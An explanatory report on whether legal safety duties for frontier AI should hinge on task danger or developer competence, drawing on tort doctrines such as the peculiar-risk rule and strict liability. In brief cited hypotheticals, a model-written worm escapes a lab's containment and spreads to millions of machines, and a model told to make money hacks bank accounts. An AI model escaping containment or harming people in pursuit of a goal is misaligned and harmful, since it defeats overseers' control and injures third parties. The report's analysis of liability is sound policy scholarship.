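# Should safety obligations for capable AI depend on the danger of the task or the competence of the developer?

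## The question and the legal terms it needs

Most activities require only ordinary care. Someone who blasts rock or digs beside a neighbour's foundations owes more. When this extra duty begins could depend on how dangerous the work is or on how competent the people doing it are. Courts, governments and AI companies now face this choice over capable AI models, which are general-purpose systems that can write software, carry out research and act on a computer with little supervision.

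Suppose a highly skilled AI laboratory instructs a model to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, to find out whether it can. A small firm where nobody knows much about AI uses the same model to sort invoices by supplier and due date. The laboratory should owe special precautions if obligations depend on the danger of the task, and the small firm should owe them if obligations depend on competence. There is a case for each answer, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical test of this kind in which the worm exploits a flaw in the company's containment, escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Skill makes such an accident less likely, but only someone who runs such a test can have one, whereas the small firm's mistakes would mostly result in badly sorted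 invoices.

Arguments about the two cases often mix up three questions: what fact brings an obligation into force (the trigger), what the person under the obligation must do (its content), and who bears the loss when harm occurs (payment). A single rule can answer each question on a different basis. For example, a legislature might require special precautions from anyone who tests a model's ability to write worms, which makes danger the trigger. It might also require qualified security engineers to design the containment, which makes competence part of the content. And it might make the company pay for any escape even if the engineers did everything right, so that payment doesn't depend on skill. Someone who thinks competence matters a great deal can therefore still reject it as the trigger.

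In a 1938 case against a coal company, the House of Lords treated an owner's competence as relevant to what the owner had to do, but not to whether the owner was liable. It held that an employer must provide a safe system of work. Lord Macmillan added that an owner without the technical qualifications to manage the work had to act through someone who had them, but remained liable if that person failed, "no matter how competent the agent". The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) quotes the case at length.

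Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish mandates that apply before any harm, penalties for ignoring them, and damages that a court awards to victims afterwards. A regulator can fine a laboratory for skipping a required test even if nobody gets hurt, but a court can award damages only if there is a victim.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most of the vocabulary comes from tort law, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message is negligent. If she hits the cyclist because of a brake fault that no reasonable inspection would have revealed, the cyclist has no negligence claim against her.

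Under American law, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone owes this duty of reasonable care by default to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. It does not depend on a contract or a new statute, so AI developers already owe it. When courts decide what care was reasonable, they often treat the breach of a relevant safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they give heavy weight to a failure to follow industry standards. Complying with regulations helps a defendant but does not usually settle the matter. The care required also increases with the risk, even when no special rule is triggered, so carrying petrol requires more care than carrying milk.

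Strict liability is liability for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. Suppose a man keeps a tiger in a well-built enclosure, a storm brings down the fence, and the tiger mauls a neighbour. The man must pay for the harm even though the enclosure was well built. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. Strict liability does not ban these activities or prescribe particular precautions. It leaves the choice of precautions to the person carrying out the activity, who has a strong financial reason to choose effective precautions.

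The difference matters to the victims of the escaped worm. In a negligence suit they would have to show that the laboratory's containment fell short of reasonable care, using technical details that the laboratory understands far better than they do. Under strict liability they would not have to show this, but they would still have to trace the damage to the laboratory, which can also be hard. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

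### Contractors and the people who hire them

The oldest disputes about danger and competence concern people who pay others to do risky work. An independent contractor is someone who agrees to produce a result for another person and controls how the work is done. *Independent Contractor*, a standard jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal court, likewise requires that the hirer have no control, and no right of control, over the "manner and means" of the work.

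The classic Californian example is the case of Franklin Privette, a schoolteacher who hired a roofing firm to put a new tar and gravel roof on a duplex he owned. He first checked the firm's references and established that it had a licence and insurance for its workers. The firm decided how to do the work, and Privette was not there when its foreman told an employee to carry ten five-gallon buckets of hot tar up a ladder. The employee fell, and the tar burned him.

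People who hire contractors are not normally liable for a contractor's carelessness. In *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), the California Supreme Court gave the traditional reasons: the hirer has no right to control how the work is done, the work is the contractor's own enterprise, and the contractor can include the cost of precautions and insurance in the price. In *Gonzalez v. Mathis* (2021), the court gave another reason, that people typically hire contractors for their expertise. The injured man was a professional window washer who advertised his skill with hard-to-reach skylights. He slipped from a path about 20 inches wide at the edge of a customer's roof, a hazard he had known about for years. The court declined to make homeowners liable for known hazards of this sort because it assumed that a contractor is usually better placed to judge whether and how the job can be done safely.

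That is an argument from competence, and an AI developer who wants regulators to leave safety to its engineers is making a similar one. The analogy is limited because both Californian decisions concern injuries to contractors and their workers, who took on the job and can usually claim workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays regardless of fault. A passer-by under the ladder never agreed to anything, and the roofer's expertise does little to help her if she is injured and the roofer cannot pay.

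The rule that protects hirers from liability has many exceptions, partly for the sake of injured people. The California Supreme Court in *Privette* repeated an old remark that the rule matters mainly as "a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". A hirer who keeps control over part of the job, and uses it carelessly in a way that contributes to the injury, can be liable. So can a landowner who fails to warn of a hidden hazard that the contractor could not reasonably have found. Under the peculiar-risk rule, a hirer is also liable to outsiders when a contractor is careless in work that carries a special danger of its own.

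Even then, the hirer may not ultimately pay. A hirer who compensates a bystander under the peculiar-risk rule is entitled to recover the money from the contractor at fault, a right called indemnity. The hirer therefore bears the loss mainly when the contractor is insolvent. In *Privette*, the court said that one purpose of the rule is to spare injured bystanders from having to depend on the contractor's solvency.

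A non-delegable duty is one whose holder stays liable for a breach even after hiring someone else to perform it. *Woodland* arose from a school swimming lesson in which a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged negligence by the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. Neither worked for the education authority, which had bought the lessons from an independent contractor. The lower courts rejected her claim that the authority owed her a non-delegable duty, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them, the UKSC Blog reports. The Court reasoned that such a duty extends beyond being careful to "procuring the careful performance of work delegated to others". The authority could therefore be liable if the teacher or the lifeguard was careless. This is not strict liability, because the authority would owe nothing under this duty if both had taken reasonable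 care.

The non-delegable duty in *Woodland* came from the relationship between a school and a vulnerable child in its charge, which counts against treating danger and competence as the only possible grounds for a duty. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, recognised a group of non-delegable duties that arise from hazardous work, but he said that teaching children to swim is not "extra-hazardous" on any view. He also did not rely on any lack of skill in the authority. Schools and hospitals that use AI systems have the same kind of relationship with their pupils and patients. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) records that the latest English legal statement on AI harms, from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, expands its treatment of non-delegable duties.

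### From developer to deployer to task

AI systems have no legal personality, as the law firm Freshfields notes in its account of the taskforce's statement, so nobody can sue them. Courts instead have to divide responsibility among the people and companies involved, which requires knowing what each one does.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) follows a model through several stages. The developer first trains it on an enormous body of data, including much of the text on the internet. The developer then improves the model's abilities, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and fine-tuning, which is additional training on data from a particular field. Next, the developer can release the model by selling access while keeping it on its own computers, publishing it for others to download, or widening access in stages.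 If the developer uses the model within the company, it is also the deployer. Otherwise, the deployer is another firm or person, who connects the model to tools such as an email account or a web browser, grants it permissions and gives it a goal. A model set up to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight is often called an AI agent, although *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) also includes systems that people partly supervise.

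Danger can enter at any of these stages. In training, it comes from what the model learns to do and from the tests that developers run to find out, such as the worm test. Competence at this stage means being able to discover a dangerous skill and contain it. Release gives strangers access to the model, some of them malicious, and a competent developer will have assessed the scope for misuse and built safeguards against it. At deployment, the danger depends heavily on the set-up. A model that can read invoices can do less damage than one that can also pay them. The danger also depends on the goal the model is given, which can lead to harm that nobody intended. In another hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues, a user tells a model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. By this stage, the deployer's competence matters as well as the developer's, and buying access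 to a model does not give the deployer the developer's skill.

The person who gets hurt may have no part in developing or using the AI. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in her treatment. Unlike the driver, the patient has no control over the risk.

How courts will divide liability along this path is still uncertain. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UK taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, while professionals may be liable for using AI negligently. Much therefore depends on what counts as "unforeseeable", a term that van der Merwe and colleagues think judges can interpret flexibly. In the United States, the American Law Institute began a project to guide courts, *Principles of the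 Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2024, and it was still at the draft stage in June 2026.

### Stand-ins for danger and competence

Danger and competence are both hard to measure. The usual substitutes are a firm's size, its spending, and a model's training compute, meaning the amount of calculation used to train it. These are easy to count, but none of them measures danger or competence directly. A rich company can be careless, and a small one can be excellent or can do something reckless with a model it downloaded for free. Training compute is at best a rough guide to a model's abilities, and it doesn't distinguish between tasks. The worm test and the invoice sorter involve the same model, so their training compute is the same. A legislature may still decide that a substitute is good enough for its purpose, but it then has to show that the substitute tracks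 danger or competence, whichever the rule is meant to address.

### The main positions

One camp would require special precautions from anyone who takes on a task with a special danger, however skilled they are. Supporters of use-based rules would list dangerous uses in legislation in advance. Others prefer capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model has a certain dangerous ability, whatever its users want from it. Those who put competence first would license or vet developers and deployers, and give those with a proven record more discretion. Advocates of entity-based regulation would impose duties on the largest developers as firms, whatever they build.

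The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* for strict liability and wider punitive damages, which go beyond the amount needed for compensation. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis for suits against developers, alongside regulation that applies before harm occurs. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that every company developing sufficiently powerful models should have to take certain precautions, whatever its own assessment of the risk. Otherwise, they argue, the companies that judge their own models safest, rightly or wrongly, will be the most eager to deploy them.

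## The peculiar-risk rule: when dangerous work calls for special precautions

Courts had to choose between danger and competence long before AI models existed. The peculiar-risk rule, which came out of those cases, began in England with *Bower v Peate* (1876). A man hired a builder to pull down and rebuild his house. The job meant digging out soil that supported the house next door, so the builder also had to underpin the neighbour's foundations, or give them new support from below. The underpinning was defective and the neighbour's house was damaged. The man argued that he was not liable because he had hired a contractor, but the court held him liable, according to a summary by isurv, an information service for surveyors.

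Chief Justice Cockburn said that anyone who orders work that will naturally injure a neighbour unless precautions are taken must see that they are taken, and cannot escape this duty by hiring someone else. His reasoning does not depend on the builder's competence.

American courts took up the idea slowly. California's Supreme Court first recognised a version of it in 1915. A company had hired painters to paint a large sign on the side of its building. They left a bucket of paint unsecured on a rising platform, and it fell and struck the plaintiff. The court accepted that a hirer is liable for dangers inherent in the work, but it thought a falling bucket was too unlikely to count as one. Welsh (1988), in *Clarifying the Peculiar Risk Doctrine*, points out that the drafters of the Restatement (Second) of Torts later used the same facts as an example of a danger the rule covers.

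A Restatement is an organised summary of American case law, published by the American Law Institute, and it binds nobody until a court adopts it. The second edition, from 1965, sets out the peculiar-risk rule in four sections, and California's highest court adopted this version in 1968.

### The four sections

Under section 413, a hirer who should recognise that the work is likely to create a peculiar risk unless someone takes special precautions must require them in the contract or take reasonable care to arrange them in some other way. A hirer who does neither is liable for the physical harm that results from their absence. Lawyers call this direct liability because the fault is the hirer's own.

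Section 416 covers hirers who did provide for special precautions. Suppose a building owner's contract requires the roofer to keep his tar below a certain temperature, and the roofer ignores the clause and burns down the house next door. The owner may have done nothing wrong but is still liable. This is vicarious liability, or liability for someone else's fault.

Section 427 states much the same rule. It applies to work with a "special danger" that the hirer knows, or has reason to know, is inherent in the work or normal to it. The drafters admitted the overlap. They suggested that section 416 suits jobs that need one specific precaution, such as a railing around a hole in the pavement, while section 427 suits jobs with several hazards, such as blasting or painting on a scaffold above a highway.

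Section 426 limits the hirer's liability by excluding the contractor's collateral negligence. Negligence is collateral if it lies solely in the improper way the contractor did the work, it creates a risk that is not inherent in or normal to that work, and the hirer had no reason to expect it when they made the contract. In the Restatement's example, the hirer expects the contractor to excavate with a bulldozer, or picks and shovels, but the contractor uses explosives. The hirer is not liable if the blast injures a passer-by.

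Welsh argues that one section would have been enough, because choosing among 413, 416 and 427 never changes the result and section 426 only states the same rule in reverse. That is fair from the victim's point of view, but the difference between 413 and 416 matters more to a hirer. If section 413 stood alone, a hirer could protect himself with a careful contract. Where section 416 applies, the contract is not enough, and he is safe only if the contractor actually does the work properly.

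### What a hirer may leave to a competent contractor

The drafters explained the word "peculiar" in comment b to section 413, which begins with the example of a man who hires a trucker. Anyone in his position knows that the truck might go too fast or have bad brakes and hurt someone on the road. Knowing in general that contractors can be careless does not make the rule apply. Careful driving and working brakes are routine precautions that any careful contractor would take. A hirer who has used reasonable care to find someone "competent and careful" may leave these precautions to the contractor and need not mention them in the contract.

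The comment then covers dangers that arise from the character or location of the work and for which a reasonable person would see the need for special precautions. For these dangers, choosing a good contractor is no longer enough. The drafters added that a peculiar risk need not be abnormal for the type of work or abnormally great. It only has to be a special, recognisable danger that comes from the work itself. California's highest court, for instance, has allowed a jury to find a peculiar risk in a nine-foot trench with unsupported walls, even though construction crews dig trenches all the time.

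The rule therefore contains both of the tests that this report compares. A hirer who picks a competent contractor is not liable if the contractor neglects routine precautions, such as maintaining brakes. The danger of the work determines whether a precaution is routine or special, and the hirer is liable for a contractor's negligent failure to take special precautions even if the contractor was competent. A contractor's skill still matters in practice, because the hirer is liable only if the contractor was negligent. If a skilled crew takes every reasonable precaution and the neighbour's house still burns down, she cannot recover under the peculiar-risk rule and would need strict liability.

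The hirer's own knowledge also matters, and a more expert hirer is easier to hold liable. The drafters compared a widow who hires a builder to put up a house with a property developer who hires the same builder for the same house. The developer should foresee more of the dangers. In *Jimenez v. Pacific Western Construction* (1986), another Californian case about a collapsed trench, the construction company argued that the court should consider how much it knew about trenching. The court answered that a hirer's knowledge of the work matters only when there is no evidence that the hirer actually foresaw the danger. Here there was such evidence, because the company's president had known that the trench needed a permit and had known the safety standards.

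### The tar kettle fire

In *Henderson Brothers Stores, Inc. v. Smiley* (1981), the California Court of Appeal applied both tests to the same roofer and reached different results. In December 1971, Charles Smiley was putting a new asphalt roof on L. A. MacDonald's building. He had placed his tar kettle, a large vessel for melting asphalt, in a passageway between the building and the Hendersons' warehouse. The kettle erupted, threw flames 10 to 20 feet into the air and set fire to the warehouse. The Hendersons sued Smiley, MacDonald and the company that had recently sold Smiley the kettle. Smiley's insurers settled for $25,000, leaving MacDonald and the seller as defendants.

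Witnesses at the trial explained how such a fire starts. Asphalt gives off vapour above 300 degrees Fahrenheit. At 550 to 600 degrees the vapour forms an explosive mixture, and at 620 degrees the molten asphalt can ignite it by itself. A fire can also start well below 620 degrees, because the surfaces of the heating tubes inside the kettle are at 900 to 1,500 degrees, and the tubes are exposed if the roofer lets the asphalt run low. Carbon deposits add to the danger because they make the kettle overheat and sustain any fire that starts.

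Small flashes are common and unavoidable, and the operator can usually smother them by closing the lid. An officer of the manufacturer said that a flash in a properly filled kettle might blow the lid open and frighten the operator but would pose no real danger of fire. A professor of civil engineering testified that an exploding kettle "can be a tremendous flamethrower". After this fire, the thermostat was at 550 degrees, though one expert put the proper setting at about 450. The kettle contained a good deal of carbon, and two experts thought the asphalt level had been too low.

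After nine days of evidence, the trial judge dismissed the claim against MacDonald without letting the jury decide it. The judge reasoned that kettles are easy to control in normal use, and that a fire like this one requires a careless operator or a defect. The appeal court found two mistakes in this reasoning. First, the rule presupposes that somebody was careless, so an operator's carelessness cannot by itself take a case outside it. Second, work can carry a peculiar risk even if a careful person could do it safely. Overheating the asphalt, letting it run low and leaving carbon in the kettle were all failures to guard against fire, the danger that made hot roofing special. MacDonald had also admitted that he knew about the fire hazard beforehand. The court held that a jury had to consider whether MacDonald was liable.

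The claims about Smiley's competence all failed. The Hendersons argued that MacDonald had been careless in choosing him, but Smiley had a licence and many years in business, and he had satisfactorily done small repair jobs for MacDonald three or four times a year for about four years. The Hendersons also accused the kettle's seller of negligent entrustment, which means supplying something to someone the supplier has reason to think will use it dangerously. Their evidence was that a repairman had shown Smiley and his brother how to light the kettle, found they "weren't too hot" at following him, and repeated himself. The court thought it unreasonable to infer from this that an experienced roofer, who had already owned a smaller and simpler tar kettle, did not understand the danger of fire.

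On the evidence, the roofer would have passed every check MacDonald could have made, yet he set his thermostat about 100 degrees too high, a few feet from someone else's warehouse. One fire cannot show how often licensed roofers do this, but it does show why a clean record was a good defence against the complaint that MacDonald had chosen badly but not against the complaint that he had ordered dangerous work.

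### The four factors

The California Court of Appeal also tried to say how judges should recognise a special danger. It drew four factors from earlier Californian cases.

The rule first requires that the specific danger be foreseeable in the work as the parties planned it. The court cited *Anderson v. Chancellor Western Oil* (1975), which requires that the hirer could foresee the danger as a direct consequence of the work. In *Castro v. State of California* (1981), a truck reversing towards a construction site hit the plaintiff, and the approved plan had called for trucks to approach in reverse. In *Elder v. Pacific Telephone* (1977), by contrast, the hirer was not liable because the injured workman had departed from the plan in several respects. Both MacDonald and Smiley had anticipated the danger of fire from a badly tended kettle.

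The court then asked whether the danger is "intimately connected with the work" or merely accidental. As an example of a close connection, it cited *Snyder v. Southern California Edison* (1955), as quoted in *LaCount v. Hensel Phelps Construction* (1978), for the point that using a crane to lift loads of 8 to 100 tons might well carry a peculiar risk. It also cited three cases of accidental danger. *Stark v. Weeks Real Estate* (1979) involved an electric hand saw whose blade guard no longer worked, *Holman v. State of California* (1975) a defective tractor, and *Addison v. Susanville Lumber* (1975) a contractor who had given an incompetent man the job of felling trees. Those dangers came from poor equipment or a poor choice of worker, and could have arisen on any job. Smiley, by contrast, could not have laid a hot tar roof without a kettle.

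The third factor is the degree of risk. The court relied on *West v. Guy F. Atkinson Construction* (1967), which quotes the torts scholar William Prosser. He thought the rule seemed limited to work that carries a high degree of risk in its particular surroundings, or some fairly specific risk that people can recognise in advance. The court judged the risk from the kettle to be great because asphalt vapour is very volatile and a deputy fire marshal had been to "many" tar kettle fires.

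Finally, the court considered whether anyone could have anticipated the danger and prescribed definite precautions against it. It again cited *Addison*, in which the judges had found it hard to imagine any special precaution that would remove the danger of falling trees in a rural forest. A tar kettle, by contrast, has definite precautions that roofers commonly knew: keeping the asphalt no hotter than 450 degrees, keeping the kettle reasonably full, and cleaning it now and then.

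Welsh objects to the last two factors. Comment b expressly does not require an abnormally great risk, and California's highest court followed it on this point in 1979, in *Aceves v. Regal Pale Brewing*. Even Prosser offered high risk as only one of two alternatives. The remark about the forest in *Addison* was an afterthought, because the judges had already decided that incompetent workers are too common a problem to count as a peculiar risk. Welsh fears that the two factors would become extra hurdles for injured people, and he notes that no other California appeal court had adopted the list by 1988.

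Welsh is right about the degree of risk if a court treats it as a requirement. But the judges in the tar kettle case called their factors "important determinants" and quoted comment b in full just before listing them. The factors are compatible with comment b if they are read as things to weigh. The fourth factor is also more defensible than Welsh allows, because the rule makes people liable when someone fails to take special precautions, and it is hard to apply to a danger for which nobody can name any.

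### Where the rule stops

Many Californian cases about peculiar risks concerned injured workers, who can no longer use the rule there. In *Privette*, which concerned a duplex owner's liability to a roofing employee burned by hot tar, the California Supreme Court held that hirers are not vicariously liable to a contractor's employees for the peculiar risks of the work, as it later summarised the decision in *Tverberg v. Fillner Construction, Inc.* (2010). The court extended the bar to claims under section 413 in *Toland v. Sunland Housing Group, Inc.* (1998) and to claims of negligent hiring in *Camargo v. Tjaarda Dairy* (2001). In California, an injured roofing employee's claim against the hirer therefore fails whether it is based on the danger of the job or the competence of his employer.

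In *Peone v. Regulus Stud Mills* (1987), where a falling dead tree left a logger paraplegic, the Idaho Supreme Court explained why a contractor's employees should not be able to sue the hirer under this rule. The court called the question "a close call" and listed states on both sides. It reasoned that workers' compensation already covers these employees, and that the hirer in effect pays the premiums through the contract price. If they could also sue, the hirer would face greater liability to them than to its own employees, who can claim only workers' compensation. These reasons don't apply to neighbours or passers-by, and courts have applied the rule to the general public with little hesitation.

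English courts have narrowed the rule for everyone. In *Honeywill & Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), photographers set off magnesium flash powder inside a cinema and started a fire, and the Court of Appeal held the company that had hired them liable to the cinema's owners. Later courts took this to mean that a hirer is liable for a contractor's negligence in "extra-hazardous" operations, such as removing support from adjoining houses, dangerous work on a highway and work that creates fire. Work could count as extra-hazardous even if it would cause no harm when done with care and skill.

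The English Court of Appeal narrowed the rule in *Biffa Waste Services Ltd v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH* (2008). A Swedish company had designed a ball mill for a recycling plant in Leicester. The mill was a rotating drum containing some 50 tonnes of steel balls that broke up household waste. It needed modifications, and in June 2004 welders from another firm were working in the drum when a spark ignited combustible material. The fire broke out during a tea break. A written risk assessment from the month before had listed sparks as a hazard and rated the risk of fire as medium. For the grinding work, it called for clearing away anything combustible and watching the area for an hour afterwards. The Swedish company had nobody on the site or elsewhere in the country.

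The trial judge held the Swedish company liable, partly because he regarded welding near combustible material as ultra-hazardous. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. According to Estates Gazette's summary of *Biffa*, the court thought it irrational to count the combustible material, which made the job more dangerous, but ignore the well-known precautions that would have made it safe. The right question was whether welding itself is exceptionally dangerous "whatever precautions were taken", and it is not. The WLR Daily report adds that precedent required the court to keep the old principle, so the court kept it as narrow as possible.

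The complaint about counting only half the facts has some force, but the court's own test has a strange result. An English hirer is now liable for a contractor's carelessness only where the work would have been dangerous even if done carefully, which is where carelessness matters least. MacDonald would almost certainly have escaped liability in England, since a full, clean kettle at 450 degrees is manageable. The English test also leaves out the surroundings, which comment b expressly includes. American courts keep the rule for cases like *Biffa*, where the welding firm and the company responsible for site safety were both insolvent.

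Australia rejected the principle in the High Court case *Stevens v. Brodribb Sawmilling Company Proprietary Limited* (1986). Stevens, a truck driver, was collecting logs for a sawmill. Another contractor was loading the truck with a bulldozer when a short log jammed. The contractor swung the bulldozer round before Stevens was clear, and the log rolled down the ramp and pinned Stevens against the machine. Stevens argued that the sawmill was liable because logging is extra-hazardous. The sawmill's barrister argued that danger affects only how much care someone must take, not whether they owe a duty. Four of the five judges held that liability for extra-hazardous work is not part of Australian law.

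In Australia, danger still matters under ordinary negligence law. The judges in *Stevens* agreed that a business that brings contractors together for risky work, and has to coordinate them, must prescribe a safe system of work. But in 2009, Mondaq reports, the High Court confirmed that a hirer who takes reasonable care to engage contractors competent to run their own systems of work is not liable merely because one of them is negligent. Of the legal systems discussed here, Australia's relies most on competence. The High Court had already limited that reliance in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), in which an occupier was liable for a contractor's careless welding next to flammable packaging. According to a case note listed by vLex, that decision expanded the categories of non-delegable duty.

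The American Law Institute kept the rule in section 59 of its Third Restatement. A hirer who knows or should know that an activity poses a peculiar risk is vicariously liable if the contractor is negligent about that risk. The drafters also kept the word "peculiar", so the old argument over its meaning remains.

### Why judges draw the line in different places

The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Farmers Investment Co. v. Galloska* (1966) arose when a cotton trailer with no safety chain came loose from a pickup truck in Tucson and struck a twelve-year-old girl. A jury found the company that had hired the cotton picker liable, but the appeal court reversed the verdict. The judges reasoned that every task is unique in some way, so "one can find 'peculiar' risks in any job", and a rule covering all of them would remove the general protection for hirers. A safety chain is a routine precaution whenever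 one vehicle tows another, whatever the trailer is carrying.

Similar facts can also lead to opposite results. In California, a jury may find that an unsupported trench is a peculiar risk, but a Montana court held in 1986 that a contractor's failure to shore up a trench in the standard way was not a peculiar risk. Several California judges have given up on defining the term and instead compare the case before them with a list of earlier ones, which helps little when none of those cases is similar.

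In *Sievers v. McClure* (1987), the Alaska Supreme Court traced the trouble to a contradiction in comment b. Albert Sievers was helping a roofer thaw ice from a sloping roof with a propane torch when he slipped and fell to his death. The roofer had not installed the fall protection that state rules required. Sievers's estate relied on the part of the comment under which a peculiar risk need not be abnormal for the type of work. The construction company that had hired the roofer relied on the part that leaves ordinary dangers to the contractor. The court rejected the part that favoured Sievers, so in Alaska a hirer is liable only for dangers that contractors do not routinely meet in their line of work. The court had earlier allowed a claim where the state knew that the rock along a highway project was badly fractured and the contractor did not.

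The judges based their reasoning on the contractor's expertise, as the Californian court later did in the window washer's case. A hirer who had to choose the safety equipment might well choose badly, and "an uninformed choice would not make the worksite a safer place".

Defenders of the broader rule reply that hirers have other ways to make work safer. Hirers can choose a contractor who is both skilled and able to pay for damage, demand indemnity, and buy insurance and pass on the cost in their prices. Defenders also say that the hirer gets most of the benefit of the work. These arguments can apply to an owner like MacDonald even if he knows nothing about thermostats, but they depend on his having some bargaining power and some choice of roofers. A property company is more likely to have both than a widow with a leaking roof.

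Welsh also thinks the line is easier to find than judges suggest. He would ask whether the danger can be separated from the job. A job can be done without a saw that has a broken guard, but work in a deep trench can't be done without the trench. This test helps with the easy cases. The tar kettle is harder, because Smiley needed a kettle but not an overheated one, just as the workman in *Stark* needed a saw but not one with a broken guard.

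Much of the disagreement is about which risks a danger must be compared with to count as special. The Alaskan judges compared it with the daily work of the trade, so ice on a roof in November is ordinary. By that standard the tar kettle was ordinary too, since every roofer knew how to prevent a fire, and the three precautions in the case look like what comment b calls routine. The Californian judges must have been comparing the kettle with the risks that people in general run, such as traffic. By that standard, a kettle of asphalt at several hundred degrees beside somebody's warehouse is plainly special, even if roofers are used to it.

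The Californian comparison fits the rule's purpose better, at least when the victim is an outsider. Bystanders and neighbours need protection from a contractor's insolvency even when the danger is familiar within the trade. Sievers, by contrast, was a worker, and workers' compensation covered his death, though only up to its limits. The Alaskan test would also let a trade make a danger ordinary just by taking the risk every day. An AI laboratory that had its models write computer worms every week could then call the danger routine.

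## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and the proposal to apply it to frontier AI

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities goes further than the peculiar-risk rule because it applies even when nobody was careless. Several legal writers want courts or legislatures to apply it to the makers of the most powerful AI models.

The modern rule began with the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had chosen competent people, but the Court of Exchequer Chamber held him liable in 1866, and the House of Lords agreed in 1868. Justice Blackburn said that a person who brings onto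 his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". The Lords confined the principle to "non-natural" uses of land. Because the contractors had been careless, Fletcher could probably have won ten years later under *Bower v Peate*, but Blackburn's principle did not depend on their carelessness.

American courts have used strict liability mostly for explosives. New York was slower than most states to do so, and from 1893 a victim there had to prove negligence unless the blast had thrown rocks or other material onto her property. In November 1962, two firms digging a tunnel for the city set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. A tenant returned to find a cracked wall, a broken window and a ruined cement floor. Spano did not try to show that the firms had been careless.

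In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), one of the cases in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, New York's highest court abandoned the old distinction. Chief Judge Fuld wrote that the question was who should pay for the damage, not whether to forbid blasting. He saw no reason to leave the cost with the neighbour when blasting stays risky however carefully people do it. Spano still had to prove that the blast had damaged her garage. The blasting firms' expert blamed poor maintenance, and the court sent that dispute back to the lower court.

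### The tests in the Restatements

Section 519 of the Second Restatement makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity liable for the resulting harm, even if they took "the utmost care". The liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry loaded with dynamite runs over a pedestrian, she has to prove negligence, because any lorry could have hit her.

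Section 520 lists six factors for judges to consider when they decide which activities count:

- whether there is a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
- how likely it is that any harm will be great
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is a matter of common usage
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

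The case of *Guille v. Swan* (1822) fits all six. A balloonist came down in a vegetable garden in New York City, and the crowd that ran to help him trampled the crop. The owner of the garden sued him and won. The balloonist hadn't been careless, because nobody at the time could control exactly where a balloon landed. He might easily have come down on the crowd instead. Few people flew balloons, a crowded city was a bad place to do it, and the public gained little from the sport.

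Section 20 of the Third Restatement reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The activity's location and value are no longer separate factors.

### The leak at Blue Island

The leading American case on what care can prevent is about a leaking railway car. On 2 January 1979, American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile into a leased tank car at its plant in Louisiana. Acrylonitrile, which is used to make acrylic fibres and plastics, is highly toxic and can catch fire at 30 degrees Fahrenheit. A week later the car reached the Blue Island yard, just south of Chicago, where the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad transferred cars between different railways' trains.

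Several hours after the car arrived, workers saw liquid gushing from its bottom outlet, whose lid had broken. A supervisor needed two hours to stop the leak, and about 4,000 gallons escaped. About 3,000 residents had to leave their homes for a few hours. State environmental officials ordered the railroad to clean up the spill, which cost it $981,022.75. The railroad sued Cyanamid for the money, claiming that Cyanamid had maintained the car negligently and that sending the chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous.

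In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), District Judge Moran ruled for the railroad on the second claim. According to Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, the judge gave most weight to the location, a rail yard next to people's homes. He held that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of a spill. Cyanamid argued that shipping acrylonitrile by tank car was common because it happened almost daily. The judge replied that common usage depends on how many people take part, and that very few people ship it this way.

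The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed him in 1990, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner that American law students still read. Posner suggested starting with whether care can eliminate the risk. If it can, he reasoned, courts have no need to replace negligence, the ordinary rule. Strict liability is for accidents that care cannot prevent but that someone might avoid by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it.

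Acrylonitrile does not corrode the valves of a properly maintained tank car, so somebody had been careless. It might have been the car's owner, Cyanamid, the railway that hauled the car north, or the switching line itself, which had failed to notice the broken lid. Posner thought the danger of a spill was "negligible" with careful maintenance. He dismissed the lower court's point about inevitable risk as a truism, because anything can happen and the question is how likely a spill is when people take care.

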